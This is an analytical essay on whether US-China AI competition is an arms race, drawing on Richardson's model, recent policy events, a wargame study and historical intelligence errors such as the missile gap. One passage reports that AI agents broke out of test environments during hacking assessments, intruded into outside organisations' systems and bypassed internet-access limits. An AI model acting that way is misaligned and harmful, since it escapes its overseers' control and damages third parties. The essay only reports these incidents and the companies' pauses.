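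Beliefs about the rival affect the reaction term. Fatigue is the burden of what the state already spends. Richardson called the final constant "grievance", but it can stand for anything that would keep a state building if its rival stopped, including profit and votes. "Domestic term" is therefore a better name here.

Suppose that for both states fatigue is 1, reaction is 0.5 and the domestic term is 10. Each state's effort stops changing when it equals half the rival's effort plus 10, so both settle at 20. Half of that effort is domestic, since each state would settle at 10 if it ignored the other. Now suppose each state overestimates the other's effort by 50%. Each sees its rival's effort as 30 instead of 20 and increases its own, and both efforts rise until they settle at 40.

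If only one of them makes this mistake, it settles at 28, and the other, which judges its rival correctly, goes up to 24 in response. If each thinks the other is making twice its real effort, they never settle.

Two states with accurate beliefs would also settle at 40 if their domestic terms were 20 instead of 10, so an outsider couldn't tell exaggerated fear from strong domestic pressure using the spending figures alone. The difference would appear only if beliefs changed. Good intelligence about the rival would bring the frightened states back down to 20 but leave the others at 40.

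### What statisticians have found

Richardson tested the model on the military spending of the two European alliances between 1908 and 1914. Spending grew faster and faster, which was consistent with the model, and he took this as support. But arms manufacturers and their friends in government could have produced the same growth in each country, even if no country was reacting to its rivals.

Later tests have mostly contradicted Richardson's model. *Arms Race Modeling* (Majeski and Jones, 1981) examined twelve pairs of countries commonly described as being in arms races. In most pairs, the two countries' spending was independent, and where it was linked, Richardson's equation didn't describe the link well. *Is there an Arms Race between Greece and Turkey?* (Dunne, Nikolaidou and Smith, 2005) found that the two countries' spending was connected over the long run, but not in the way Richardson's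 equation describes. India and Pakistan fit the model better. Smith reports that their spending between 1962 and 1997 did look like action and reaction, but the pattern seems to have broken down at about the time both countries went nuclear.

These results count against the view that states mostly arm because their rivals do. They are weaker evidence against the view that beliefs drive races, because the tests use the rival's actual spending. A government that arms against an imaginary threat, as the United States did when it wrongly thought it was behind in missiles, might appear not to be reacting at all.

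The tests also struggle to isolate a rival's influence, because last year's budget usually predicts this year's very well and leaves little for the rival's spending to explain. The results can also depend on the exchange rate a researcher uses to compare the two budgets. Smith warns that researchers have so many such choices that they can keep trying versions until one confirms what they already believed.

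Nobody could run a convincing test of this sort on AI, because the competition is only about a decade old and much of the spending is secret or hard to separate from spending on other computing. Looking at what happened just before and after particular decisions is more useful.

### What set off China's 2017 plan?

In July 2017 China's State Council published a plan to make the country the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. People who think China was reacting to others usually point first to AlphaGo, a program from Google's London laboratory DeepMind. In March 2016 it beat the South Korean champion Lee Sedol by four games to one at Go, a game invented in China. Kai-Fu Lee, who once ran Google's business in China, has called AlphaGo's victories China's "Sputnik moment". AlphaGo also beat the Chinese champion Ke Jie in May 2017, but that was too late to have prompted the plan, because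 Premier Li Keqiang had already put AI in his annual report to the legislature that March.

American policy may have mattered too. In October 2016 the Obama White House published a report on the future of AI and a national research strategy. The following year, Elsa Kania and Gregory Allen argued in *Foreign Policy* that Beijing was using America's own plan. Chinese military writers were also studying the Pentagon's 2014 "Third Offset" strategy, which was itself a response to Chinese and Russian advances in conventional weapons and aimed to make up for them with AI and autonomous machines.

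The 2017 plan partly supports this account. It describes AI as a new focus of international competition and notes that other leading countries were drawing up strategies. It also calls AI a new engine of economic growth and sets a target of 1 trillion yuan, roughly $150 billion, for the core AI industry by 2030.

China would almost certainly have had some kind of AI plan anyway. The State Council had included AI in its "Internet Plus" programme for modernising industry in July 2015, eight months before AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol. A three-year AI plan followed in May 2016, probably too soon after the match for officials to have started it from nothing. AlphaGo and the American reports more likely raised AI from one item in an industrial programme to a national strategy of its own. Beliefs did have an effect, then, but they were mainly beliefs about progress, since the match was good evidence of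 what Google's engineers could do but gave no evidence of the US government's intentions.

### What changed after DeepSeek's R1?

The release of R1 on 20 January 2025 is a cleaner test, because the date is exact and many Americans clearly changed their minds about Chinese progress. A week later, Nvidia lost almost $600 billion of its market value in a single day, and Trump called R1 a wake-up call.

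Several decisions that people connect with R1 were already under way. Trump cancelled Biden's safety order on the day R1 came out, as the Republican platform had promised the previous summer. OpenAI and its partners announced Stargate, a plan to spend up to $500 billion on American data centres, one day later, which was too soon for them to have planned it in response. Trump ordered the AI Action Plan on 23 January, before the stock market reacted to R1. The big technology companies raised their capital spending after R1, but it had been rising steeply before then too.

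Other reactions are hard to imagine without it. State governments, beginning with Texas, banned DeepSeek's app from official devices. Sam Altman welcomed the new competitor and promised to bring some of OpenAI's releases forward. He also said that OpenAI had been on the wrong side of history about open models, and that August the company released its first open-weight language models since 2019. (The release that came soonest after R1, a model called o3-mini, is poor evidence, because Altman had already said that it was a couple of weeks away.)

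The US tightened and then loosened its controls on chip sales to China in 2025. In April the government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell China the H20, which the company had designed to comply with earlier controls. The government relented in July, and in December Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell China the more powerful H200. If alarm about Chinese progress had driven chip policy, the rules should have tightened as Chinese models improved. Nvidia's lost sales and the trade negotiations with Beijing explain the reversal more easily.

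R1 seems to have changed what American companies released and when, and it gave officials new arguments. Large programmes that began because of it are much harder to find.

### Is company spending part of an arms race?

Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned about $725 billion of capital spending for 2026, up 77 percent from the year before, according to a count Tom's Hardware reported after their first-quarter results. Public spending on AI is much smaller. Paul Scharre told Luisa Rodriguez in an interview that AI makes up roughly 1 percent of the US defence budget, which is about $9 billion if the budget is $900 billion. For China there are only outsiders' estimates. Bank of America forecast the country's AI capital spending for 2025, and Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology estimated its military spending on AI in 2021.

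| Who is spending, and on what | Amount | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Four American companies, all capital spending | $725 billion | 2026, planned |
| Pentagon, AI | about $9 billion | yearly |
| Pentagon, autonomous systems (mostly drones) | $13.4 billion | fiscal 2026, requested |
| US civilian agencies, AI research | about $3 billion | fiscal 2025, requested |
| Chinese government, AI capital spending | about $56 billion | 2025, forecast |
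| Chinese internet companies, AI capital spending | about $24 billion | 2025, forecast |
| Chinese armed forces, AI | more than $1.6 billion | yearly, 2021 estimate |

The rows are not strictly comparable. The companies' total includes warehouses and ordinary cloud computing, the two Pentagon figures overlap, and the estimate for the Chinese armed forces is old and probably low. Even so, no plausible correction would close the gap of about eighty to one between the four companies' spending and the Pentagon's AI budget. In the Chinese figures, the government spends more than twice as much as the internet companies. Profit may therefore explain much more of American development than of Chinese.

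In *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory*, Scharre argues that there is no AI arms race because the Pentagon spends relatively little on AI. Michael Wallace's definition of an arms race requires abnormal growth in military spending by rivals with roughly comparable capabilities and closely linked defence policies. Scharre accepts that the United States and China arguably meet the last two conditions, but not the one about spending. If AI is 1 percent of the defence budget, doubling it in a year would add only 1 percent to the total, while Wallace was looking for growth of more than 10 percent. Counting private investment would raise the figures, but most of that money doesn't go into weapons.

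Scharre prefers to call the military competition a security dilemma. In an interview in CNAS's *Artificial intelligence arms race does not exist* (2021), he talks about the need to use AI better than adversaries do. He told Rodriguez that the real contest is over which organisation can adopt AI successfully.

If Wallace's threshold applied to AI alone, the Pentagon would easily pass it. Its AI budget requests more than doubled between 2021 and 2024, growing by about 31 percent a year before adjusting for inflation. But spending on almost any new technology grows quickly from a small base, and Wallace didn't count ordinary modernisation as a race.

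A more serious reply is that company spending has become a form of national power. In *The Great AI Game*, Späth (2026) argues that computing capacity and access to data are displacing traditional measures of that power, such as population or army size. Anthropic sells Claude to all sorts of customers, and Späth describes how the Pentagon's Maven system used it, along with software from Palantir, to help planners select more than 1,000 Iranian targets within 24 hours in February 2026.

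The University of Chicago thesis *AI and the Logic of Arms Racing* (2026) classifies competition over chips, computing power, talent and industrial capacity as a "latent" arms race, and puts US-Chinese competition mainly in this category. It argues that latent races are the kind most closely associated with paths to war.

This is a good argument that private data centres have military importance, but it doesn't explain why companies build them. Microsoft would want more data centres even if China had none, because Google and Amazon have them. But the Chinese government still has to plan for what those data centres could do, whatever the companies built them for.

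In Richardson's model, if the prospect of profit raises one state's domestic term from 10 to 20, that state's arms level settles at about 33. Its rival's level rises from 20 to about 27, even though the rival's domestic pressures haven't changed and it has misjudged nothing. Profit can therefore speed up a race between governments even if neither comes to think worse of the other.

The thesis also claims that calling the competition an arms race helps to create one. CEPA takes such declarations less seriously, saying that politicians usually use them to get more money, criticise whoever is in office or call for precautions. Both may be right, since an official who wins a budget by exaggerating still buys real equipment, which the rival can see.

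### Companies that paused

A common argument against slowing down is that whoever stops will lose to someone who doesn't. According to CNAS, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind revealed in the summer of 2026 that AI agents had broken out of closed test environments during assessments of their hacking skills. Agents from OpenAI and Anthropic broke into the systems of outside organisations, and both companies then stopped some of their work.

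For two weeks, OpenAI suspended part of its reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns by trial and error. OpenAI wrote in *Path to Astra* (2026) that it also held back its largest planned training run until 28 August. Anthropic wrote in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it paused training in its riskier environments for several weeks. In September, OpenAI stopped training its most capable models after another agent bypassed limits on its internet access, according to Press Trust of India. Reuters reported that OpenAI also shelved a model it had planned to release in October.

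Fear of rivals does not make slowing down impossible. Both companies had strong competitors at home and in China, yet both gave up time they could have used to get ahead.

But the companies gave up little by pausing. OpenAI began releasing its GPT-6 Astra model on 3 September, and Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September. They also didn't clearly choose safety over profit, because a company whose software breaks into other people's computers can expect lawsuits, investigations and nervous customers. The pauses put them at less of a competitive disadvantage than they might have, since two of the leading competitors had the same kind of trouble at about the same time. If a company stopped for six months and let a competitor overtake it, that would be stronger evidence that it put safety above profit. Dario Amodei's call for the whole industry to slow down suggests he doesn't expect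 companies to do that alone.

The pauses are even weaker evidence about governments. OpenAI and Anthropic paused because of something their own agents had done, and neither had to decide whether to let China take the lead. Trump would have to make that decision, and at the time he was promising not to slow down.

### Forty-three simulated races

Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2024) put people in that position, though only in a role-playing game called "Intelligence Rising". *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* reports on 43 sessions they ran between September 2020 and July 2024. Teams play the American and Chinese governments and technology companies such as Alphabet and Tencent. In each turn, which represents two years, every team divides its research effort among projects and chooses up to two policy actions. Teams commit to their choices before they know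 what the others have chosen, and can keep some moves secret.

A facilitator then works out what happens, sometimes with dice. If a team deploys the game's most advanced AI (roughly what others call AGI), its safety usually depends partly on another roll.

In almost every session, the facilitator explicitly offered the deploying team a chance to delay over safety concerns. No team ever took it, although many players knew a lot about AI risk and some had spent the game lecturing governments about it. When research was public, the companies almost always raced each other. In most games governments joined in by backing their own companies, and in a large minority they competed directly. Quite a few games ended with the side that was behind launching an attack to stop the leader.

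Agreements to slow down or develop the technology jointly didn't help much. Only a few games produced one, and a player with significant research capacity usually cheated. Games often went better when the players paused earlier, before anyone had human-level AI, but Gruetzemacher and colleagues suspect that such caution is less realistic. American teams were also often preoccupied with elections, and some used their moves just to help their own party win.

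The game is a useful warning about how people might behave near the end of a race, but it is poor evidence of what causes one, because its players are in a race from the start. The game gives them victory conditions, and its designers deliberately made AI progress faster than they expected it to be in reality. No comparison group began without a race, so nobody can say how many players would have started one.

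The game's results warrant caution for other reasons too. The three facilitators had helped design the game, decided the results of players' moves and co-wrote the study. They completed the standard record for only 17 of the 43 sessions. Most players were educated Europeans and North Americans, who had to guess how Chinese leaders would act. Players may also have been more willing to gamble with humanity's future because the consequences weren't real. Real companies did pause some training in 2026, though none believed it was about to win.

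### How much weight do the beliefs deserve?

Beliefs about rivals explain export controls better than they explain other government policies, since a country doesn't normally stop its own companies from selling a profitable product to a customer it considers harmless. Fear of China explains less of the deregulation, because many Republicans and most of the industry wanted lighter rules anyway, though it may make the decision easier to defend. According to Lawfare, talk of a race leads policymakers to stop weighing costs and benefits as they would for any other technology. In China, the government's AI plans are broad mostly because it wants economic growth, while foreign progress probably explains some of their urgency.

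Military programmes respond strongly to rivals, but often because of real events rather than mistaken beliefs. As US deputy defence secretary, Robert Work asked how the United States should respond if its competitors let machines make decisions faster than humans could, even if the decisions were bad. An army might hand over control to machines just because it expected its enemy to do so. But armies also copy what works in war. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* argues that smaller wars are likely to speed up military AI competition by showing what the technology can do. Späth reports that more than 200 companies in Ukraine help to produce AI-powered drones, and Ukraine is clearly not mistaken about Russia's intentions.

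Domestic pressure can also make an armed force behave as if it were racing. *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* gives the example of the V-22 Osprey, an American aircraft that takes off like a helicopter and flies like a plane. Under pressure to keep to the schedule, its developers ran only 33 of 103 planned tests of a dangerous aerodynamic effect, which later caused a crash that killed 19 people. The programme's manager blamed a funding deadline. If the US put a half-tested AI weapon into service, an outsider might easily attribute the decision to competition with China even if it had more to do with Congress.

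Beliefs about Beijing's intentions explain very little of what companies develop. If every Chinese laboratory closed, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google would still compete with one another for customers, staff and investment. Beliefs about Chinese progress have more influence, mainly on what companies release and when. The belief that the first company to build AGI will take everything also matters, but it gives Altman as much reason to worry about Anthropic as about DeepSeek. Better relations with Beijing would probably do little to slow these companies, but would make it harder for the companies to use China as an argument against regulation.

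## What do earlier arms races show about mistaken beliefs?

Outsiders can't check most of what the US and Chinese governments believe about each other's AI, but for older arms races, historians can compare a government's secret estimates with what its rival was building. Several famous estimates were badly wrong, although the people who made them were often well informed and usually sincere.

### The German atomic bomb

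Fear of a Nazi bomb started the American and British atomic projects. Most of the scientists who pressed for these projects, including Leo Szilard and Albert Einstein in the United States, were refugees from Europe, and they had good reason to worry. German scientists had discovered nuclear fission and, according to HistoryNet, began research on uranium two years before the Americans. After the Allies attacked a Norwegian plant that produced heavy water, which some reactors use, the Germans quickly repaired it.

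The historian Alex Wellerstein, who writes the blog Restricted Data, thinks fear of a German bomb peaked among American scientists in mid-1942. That June the physicist Arthur Compton, who ran the project's Chicago laboratory, wrote that if the Germans knew what the Americans knew, they "should be dropping fission bombs on us in 1943". He expected the first American bomb in 1944. Compton had seen no intelligence about German work. He assumed that German physicists were as good as his own and would get the government support he wanted for his project. His fear seems to have been real, but it also helped him argue for a faster American programme.

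Compton was right about the physics. The Germans understood at the same time that a bomb was possible, but they thought it would take an immense effort and that nobody else was likely to succeed either. According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, Hitler decided against a crash programme in June 1942, the month of Compton's memo, because his advisers expected a bomb to take three or four years. The Americans were moving from research to production at the time, while German scientists continued modest research into reactors.

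The Allies discovered this slowly. By the end of 1943 British intelligence had concluded that the German project was making no progress towards a bomb. The British had a spy at a German scientific publisher, found it suspiciously easy to follow the movements of the leading physicist, Werner Heisenberg, and saw no sign of the factories a bomb would need. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, would not accept this as final. He replied in January 1944 that someone first had to explain why Germany would not be building a bomb, given its early interest and reports that it had enough raw material. This was close to demanding proof that no bomb programme existed, since a spy who sees no programme may have missed it.

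The Alsos mission, a team of scientists and intelligence officers whom Groves sent into Europe with the advancing armies, found better evidence. In November 1944 its scientific leader, Samuel Goudsmit, went through the papers of German physicists at the university in Strasbourg and concluded that Germany had no bomb and was unlikely to have one within a reasonable time. Groves had doubts until the following spring, when the Allies held the German scientists and their materials.

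Goudsmit later pointed out, in an account quoted in the U.S. Army's *Alsos Mission seizes French government arsenal, September 1944*, that the Americans tested their first bomb eight months after his discovery. Wellerstein knows of only one scientist who left Los Alamos when the German threat faded, Joseph Rotblat, and even he may have had other reasons. The project continued partly because Groves could always point to some remaining uncertainty, and partly because it had acquired another purpose. The scientists had wanted a bomb to deter Hitler, but it became a weapon to use against Japan, which had no bomb of its own. Fear of a rival had started the programme, but by 1944 the programme no longer depended on it, so reassurance that might have stopped the work in 1941 had little effect.

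The belief was false, but acting on it was still reasonable. The Bulletin article, which is mainly a warning against imaginary races, accepts that the scientists were right to press for a bomb in 1942, given what they knew. The project took about 0.4 percent of American national output in 1944. Even if they had put the chance of a German bomb at only 5 percent, spending that much to avoid facing Hitler without one would have been worthwhile. The article adds that Soviet spies stole the project's secrets, which helped the Soviet Union build its own bomb sooner, a harm that nobody took into account at the time.

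### The naval scare of 1909

In early 1909 the Admiralty, which ran the British navy, told the cabinet that Germany was secretly starting work on dreadnoughts ahead of its published schedule. These new big-gun battleships had made older ones obsolete. Britain had expected Germany to have 13 by the spring of 1912. The Admiralty now expected 17 and thought 21 possible, while Britain would have 18. The government had ordered only two the year before, but crowds now demanded eight with the slogan "We want eight and we won't wait".

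*Intelligence Information and the 1909 Naval Scare*, by the historian Matthew Seligmann, shows that much of the evidence behind the scare was good. In October 1908 the British naval attaché in Berlin reported that German shipyards already had contracts for two battleships in the following year's programme. Trevor Dawson, a senior manager at the arms company Vickers and a former naval officer, went to Germany to investigate. When the shipyard at Danzig refused to let him in, he walked out over the ice in front of it and saw that workers had begun a large battleship. He also reported that Krupp, which made Germany's naval guns, was buying about as much nickel for six months as the main British arms firms used in a year.

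At the end of March the German navy minister, Admiral Tirpitz, admitted that he had promised two contracts early. He said he did it to get a better price, that one yard had started work to avoid dismissing its men, and that he expected the ships no sooner than planned. The British Admiralty had caught him doing what he had previously denied, and didn't believe him. But neither ship entered service early, and in the spring of 1912 Germany had ten dreadnoughts, three fewer than Britain had expected before the scare.

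British intelligence had assumed that ships begun early would be finished early. It knew a lot about Germany's excellent shipyards and gun factories but little about what delayed shipbuilding. The German navy kept changing designs during construction, and the firms that made nearly all its armour plate had a monopoly and often delivered late. A large German ship took 36 to 40 months to build, but the director of British naval intelligence thought the Germans could build one in little more than two years.

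Seligmann presents fairly strong evidence that the Admiralty was sincere, though some historians suspect it exaggerated the danger to get more money. Reginald McKenna, the minister responsible for the navy, had made his name by cutting spending and put his career at risk by demanding more ships. One of the admirals also repeated the figures of 17 and 21 in a private letter to a colleague, whom he had no reason to mislead.

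The Admiralty was also wary of informants who stood to gain. When H. H. Mulliner, the manager of an arms factory in Coventry, warned in 1906 that Krupp was expanding, an officer wrote that he would like confirmation from "an unprejudiced source". Yet the Admiralty trusted Dawson, whose company also sold guns and warships, presumably because he had served in the navy.

The cabinet accepted the Admiralty's case and, after months of argument, agreed to a large building programme. The scare's effect is less certain. Defence-in-Depth's *Was the Anglo-German Naval Race a Mirage* (2016) rejects the view of some revisionist historians that German building did not spur the Royal Navy into determined action at all. According to the encyclopedia 1914-1918-online, Germany was a primary concern of British planners by 1908, but they were also building ships to defend a worldwide empire. Britain would have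 built some of these dreadnoughts even if Tirpitz had signed no contracts early.

### The bomber and missile gaps

At an air display near Moscow in July 1955, the Soviet Union flew a small group of its new Bison heavy bombers past the spectators, then turned them round out of sight and flew them past again. CIA's *The Riddle Inside the Enigma* reports that people later blamed this trick for the "bomber gap", the American belief that the Soviet Union was about to overtake the United States in long-range bombers. Weapons and Warfare reports that the Eisenhower administration sped up B-52 production in response, until it learned that the estimates were too high.

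American U-2 spy planes began flying over the Soviet Union in July 1956 and found far fewer than the roughly 100 Bison bombers that the US Air Force claimed were there. But a 1957 intelligence estimate still forecast that the Soviets would have 400 to 600 heavy bombers and tankers in 1960. The 1958 estimate cut this to between 100 and 200. John Eisenhower, a White House aide and the president's son, compared the two estimates in his *Memorandum From John Eisenhower to Goodpaster* and noted that analysts now thought Moscow had probably decided against rapidly building up its existing models.

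American analysts then took the shortage of bombers as a sign that the Soviet Union was concentrating on missiles. It tested an intercontinental missile in August 1957 and launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, that October. In December, American intelligence estimated that the Soviet Union could have 500 such missiles ready sometime between mid-1960 and mid-1961, according to the CIA's *History of the 'Missile Gap'* (1970). The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, encouraged this belief by boasting in 1959 that his factories were mass-producing the missiles.

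The agencies lowered their forecasts over the next two years, but not nearly enough. Parkinson and Potter (1975), in *Closing the Missile Gap*, a declassified CIA history, set the estimate of February 1960 beside the number of launchers that later analysis found:

| Date | Actual launchers | Air Force's forecast | Intelligence agencies' forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-1960 | 4 | 35 | 35 |
| Mid-1961 | 4 | 185 | 140–200 |
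| Mid-1962 | 38 | 385 | 250–350 |
| Mid-1963 | 91 | 640 | 350–450 |

The forecast for mid-1961 was between 35 and 50 times too high. American radar and listening posts could follow Soviet missile tests, so the analysts knew that the missile worked. They had almost no evidence of how many the Soviet Union had installed. In 1960 they examined about 95 possible launch sites and could confirm only one, which was the test range. Roland Inlow of the CIA calculated that a big programme would need up to half a million construction workers, and nobody could find them. But the U-2 had not photographed much of the country, so the analysts decided that there could still be launchers they had not found.

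The analysts didn't know that around 1958 the Soviet leaders had decided to build only a few of these missiles. The SS-6 was a powerful rocket, but it was clumsy as a weapon because its fuel could not stay in the tanks for long, so the leaders chose to wait for a better model. Like Compton, the analysts had correctly judged what a rival could do and then assumed that the rival was doing it.

In January 1960 the defence secretary, Thomas Gates, told Congress that there was no missile gap, because intelligence analysts now considered what the Soviets intended to build and not just what they could build. The change was sensible, but a year earlier senators had heard that the Soviet Union might soon have three times as many missiles as the United States. Lyndon Johnson, who chaired the CIA director's hearing a week later, wanted to know why the "yardstick" had changed.

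Each of the armed services also had an interest in what the estimates said. The estimate of August 1960 contained 36 dissenting footnotes, which Parkinson and Potter say supported the services' short-term interests. The Air Force, which would get much of the money for new missiles and bombers, expected 700 Soviet launchers by mid-1963. The Army and Navy expected 200, which was much closer to the actual number. But they had reason to doubt a threat that would bring the Air Force more money, so they may have been right partly by luck.

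New sources of information ended the argument in about a year. An American satellite returned its first usable photographs of the Soviet Union in August 1960. The following spring a Soviet colonel, Oleg Penkovsky, told British and American officers that the missile gap was a hoax. The revised estimate of September 1961, printed in the Office of the Historian's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961), put the current Soviet force at 10 to 25 launchers. (The Bulletin article, quoting the former official Daniel Ellsberg, says the estimate found exactly four, which was the true number that summer but is not the figure in the document.) The Air Force still believed the Soviets had about 50. The United States had about 40 missiles of this kind, so the gap was in America's favour.

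With photographs to work from, the same analysts forecast 75 to 125 Soviet launchers for mid-1963, and the actual number was 91. They also confirmed that the Soviet Union already had 250 to 300 launchers for shorter-range missiles, most of them within range of Europe. Fear of Soviet missiles was therefore reasonable in Bonn or London even while it was greatly exaggerated in Washington.

The Bulletin blames belief in a missile gap for an American rush that brought missiles into service sooner and left presidents only minutes to respond to a warning of attack. The belief helped those who wanted to build missiles faster, but the United States and the Soviet Union had both been working on them before anyone spoke of a gap, so it probably affected the pace more than the outcome.

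### Soviet biological weapons after the ban

In November 1969 President Nixon ended the American programme to develop biological weapons, and the United States destroyed its stocks over the next few years. In April 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which banned these weapons entirely. Britain's draft of the treaty had included on-site inspections, but the American and Soviet negotiators removed them.

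Leitenberg (2014), in *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*, told Congress that the Soviet leadership had approved a massive expansion of its biological weapons programme at the end of 1971, a few months before it signed the Biological Weapons Convention. The programme grew to between 40 and 50 facilities. If ordered to prepare for a major war, it could have begun making thousands of tons of biological agents within a year.

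Moscow had some reason to suspect the Americans of cheating. The FBI and the US Army had been feeding Soviet intelligence false information about American weapons research since 1965, and after Nixon's decision they used a double agent to tell Moscow that the United States was secretly continuing the work. The CIA and the White House's National Security Council found out only in early 1971, and the messages stopped by the middle of that year.

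It isn't clear how much difference this made. Bangor Daily News' *Book details soviet plans for germ warfare* (2012) reports that Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas, in their history of the programme, contend that Soviet officials at least increased production of an anthrax weapon because they wrongly believed that the United States was doing the same. But Leitenberg told Congress that, after interviewing former Soviet officials and scientists, he had concluded that the false messages did not affect the Soviet decision to violate the treaty. The documents he has seen from the Communist Party's Central Committee never mention the messages, although those documents date only from 1986 onwards.

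These findings are compatible, since a false belief could have increased anthrax production without being the reason for the programme. The Soviet Union began work on biological weapons in 1928, when no other country had such a programme. *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (Zilinskas, 2016) also points to a domestic motive. Soviet biology was well behind the West's, and scientists who wanted to introduce genetic engineering got support by promising weapons. The records of the decision itself are still secret.

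A rival's response to visible restraint, such as Nixon's decision, is supposed to show whether it is frightened or ambitious. The Soviet response looks ambitious, but it could also have come from fear, since a frightened rival may suspect a trick and American agents were telling Moscow that the decision was one. The treaty did nothing to clear this up, because it gave neither side a way to inspect the other's laboratories. Soviet intelligence searched for a secret American programme until 1992 and never found one, but it could always suppose that it was looking in the wrong place.

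Western governments learned much of the truth only after October 1989, when the director of a Soviet weapons laboratory defected to Britain. American and British officials raised the matter as many as 15 times between May 1990 and July 1991. Mikhail Gorbachev, who knew about the programme, denied that it existed. Boris Yeltsin admitted it in 1992, but Russia's three main military laboratories were still closed to outsiders when Leitenberg testified in 2014.

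### When the alarm came too late

The United States underestimated the Soviet Union as well as overestimating it, so the bomber and missile gaps alone do not show that warnings about rivals are always exaggerated. After the Second World War, American experts agreed that the Soviet Union could not have an atomic bomb before 1953, but it tested one in August 1949. Houghton points out that American intelligence had correctly judged the state of the German project only a few years earlier, so judging one rival correctly did not prevent a serious mistake about the next.

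Britain made a similar mistake about Germany in the 1930s. In November 1934 Stanley Baldwin, soon to be prime minister, told Parliament that the German air force had less than half of Britain's strength in Europe. Six months later he admitted that he had been completely wrong about how quickly it would grow. Hitler's intentions were as hostile as the pessimists feared, so a minister who had learned from 1909 to discount reports of hidden German building would have been badly prepared for him.

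### "Manhattan Project" and "Sputnik moment"

People who call for a Manhattan Project for AI, as the commission advising Congress on China did in 2024, usually mean a huge national effort to get a powerful technology first. Mateusz, writing for the research group Convergence Analysis, breaks the argument for such a project into several claims. One is that AI could give a superpower a "decisive strategic advantage", the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for a lead large enough to dominate the world. The project's supporters must also show that the United States could get this advantage soon, that it would be good for the country to have it, and that the effort would still be worthwhile after China reacted.

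The analogy makes all of these sound like things that have already happened once. But the United States did get the atomic bomb first, and had it alone for four years, without being able to dominate the Soviet Union. Mateusz thinks that a race to powerful AI could end in a similar stand-off, with two heavily armed rivals and no winner. (An AI that improved itself might be an exception.)

Mateusz also cites the journalist Garrison Lovely, who pointed out that the commission gave no evidence that Beijing wanted AGI to gain a decisive advantage. Compton had little evidence either, but his country was at war with Germany and knew that German scientists were working on uranium. Another difference is that the original project was secret. The Germans did not think the Americans would succeed, so they did not speed up in response. A programme that Congress debates in public would get China's attention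 at once, and Mateusz worries that it would cause the race it was meant to win.

The analogy is also misleading about money. Four American technology companies together plan capital spending in 2026 equal to more than 2 percent of US national output. Not all of it is for AI, but the share is much larger than the Manhattan Project took in 1944. The government would not need to create an effort on that scale, although it could direct the existing one towards its own ends.

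A "Sputnik moment" is a shock that alerts a country to a rival's progress, as Kai-Fu Lee believes AlphaGo's victories did for China. Americans who use the phrase are usually thinking of the surge of investment in science after 1957, but Sputnik also set off fears of a missile gap. The satellite proved that the Soviet Union had a powerful rocket, but not that it had hundreds of them aimed at America. That rocket, the SS-6, was much better suited to launching spacecraft than to fighting a war.

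It is easy to make the same mistake about DeepSeek's R1 model. After R1's release, an American official could reasonably have thought Chinese engineers more capable than before without changing his view of what Xi wants.

### What carries over to AI

The AI race shares the secrecy of earlier arms races. An intelligence agency that has to guess what a company is keeping secret is in much the same position as Inlow in 1960. It will be tempted to assume the worst, because nobody wants to be responsible for missing a real threat. Groves and the Admiralty reasoned this way, and neither was irrational. But a rival that sees the resulting programme may assume the worst too.

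People still gain from alarm, as Mulliner and the Air Force did. The Admiralty sensibly asked for confirmation from someone with nothing to sell, but this is harder with AI because most of the people who understand the best models work for the companies that make them. An official who wants an independent opinion on a Chinese model may find that the experts own shares in competing companies.

The missile gap closed when analysts could count launchers in photographs, but AI offers nothing equivalent to count. AI also mixes civilian and military uses, though that problem is less new. In 1959 the CIA asked a panel of American missile experts whether some of the Soviet launches it had taken for weapons tests were really for spaceflight.

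AI is in one respect easier to judge than the Soviet SS-6 missile, which officials in Washington had no way to test, because anyone can download DeepSeek's models and test them. Beliefs about released models should therefore be fairly accurate. Serious mistakes are more likely about unreleased models, military systems and a government's plans.

Correcting a mistaken belief about a rival country does less to stop an arms race when private companies are developing the technology. The US government was the Manhattan Project's only customer, and could have cancelled it when Goudsmit reported that there was no German bomb. Proof that China had no interest in AGI might end some US government programmes, but not the competition among American companies.

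The 2022 Bulletin article applied the history of false alarms to talk of an "AI gap" with China. It pointed out that the United States and its allies led in chips, research and talent, and advised readers not to panic. That was sound advice, and the lead in chips has lasted. But scepticism about a rival needs fresh evidence as much as alarm does. By 2026 the best Chinese models were close behind the best American ones, and anyone still relying on the article to judge Chinese progress would have been wrong.

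### Drawing lessons from a handful of cases

Earlier arms races show that capable, well-funded analysts can misjudge a rival in either direction. American analysts overestimated the Soviet arsenal by a factor of 35 or more in the missile gap, and they had expected the first Soviet atomic bomb years later than it came in 1949. But these cases can't show which error is more common, because they aren't a random sample. False alarms become famous when the archives open, while accurate estimates that led to sensible budgets are rarely written about. The cases therefore can't show whether fears about Chinese AI are probably exaggerated or probably justified.

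It is also hard to work out what would have happened without the mistake. Of these fears, only the fear of a German bomb clearly started a major programme, and that fear was not wholly mistaken before the summer of 1942. The naval scare and the missile gap made existing competitions faster and more expensive. A historian who thinks Britain and Germany were bound to compete at sea will give the 1909 estimates less weight than one who thinks they could have settled their differences.

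The cases are more useful as a guide to how long mistaken beliefs can last. Groves still had doubts more than a year after the first good British intelligence, and the belief in a missile gap lasted from December 1957 to September 1961. If American officials had held a mistaken belief about Chinese AI for as long as the missile gap belief lasted, and corrected it in late 2026, they would have formed it before OpenAI released GPT-4.

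## What is the case for limiting capability?

A government that might misjudge its rival for years has reason to want protection that doesn't depend on its judgment. A limit on how powerful AI may become should work whether the rival is ambitious, frightened or careless. States can agree on a limit, impose one on a rival by refusing to sell it chips, or enforce one by threatening to sabotage any project that exceeds it.

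### When the danger is in the system

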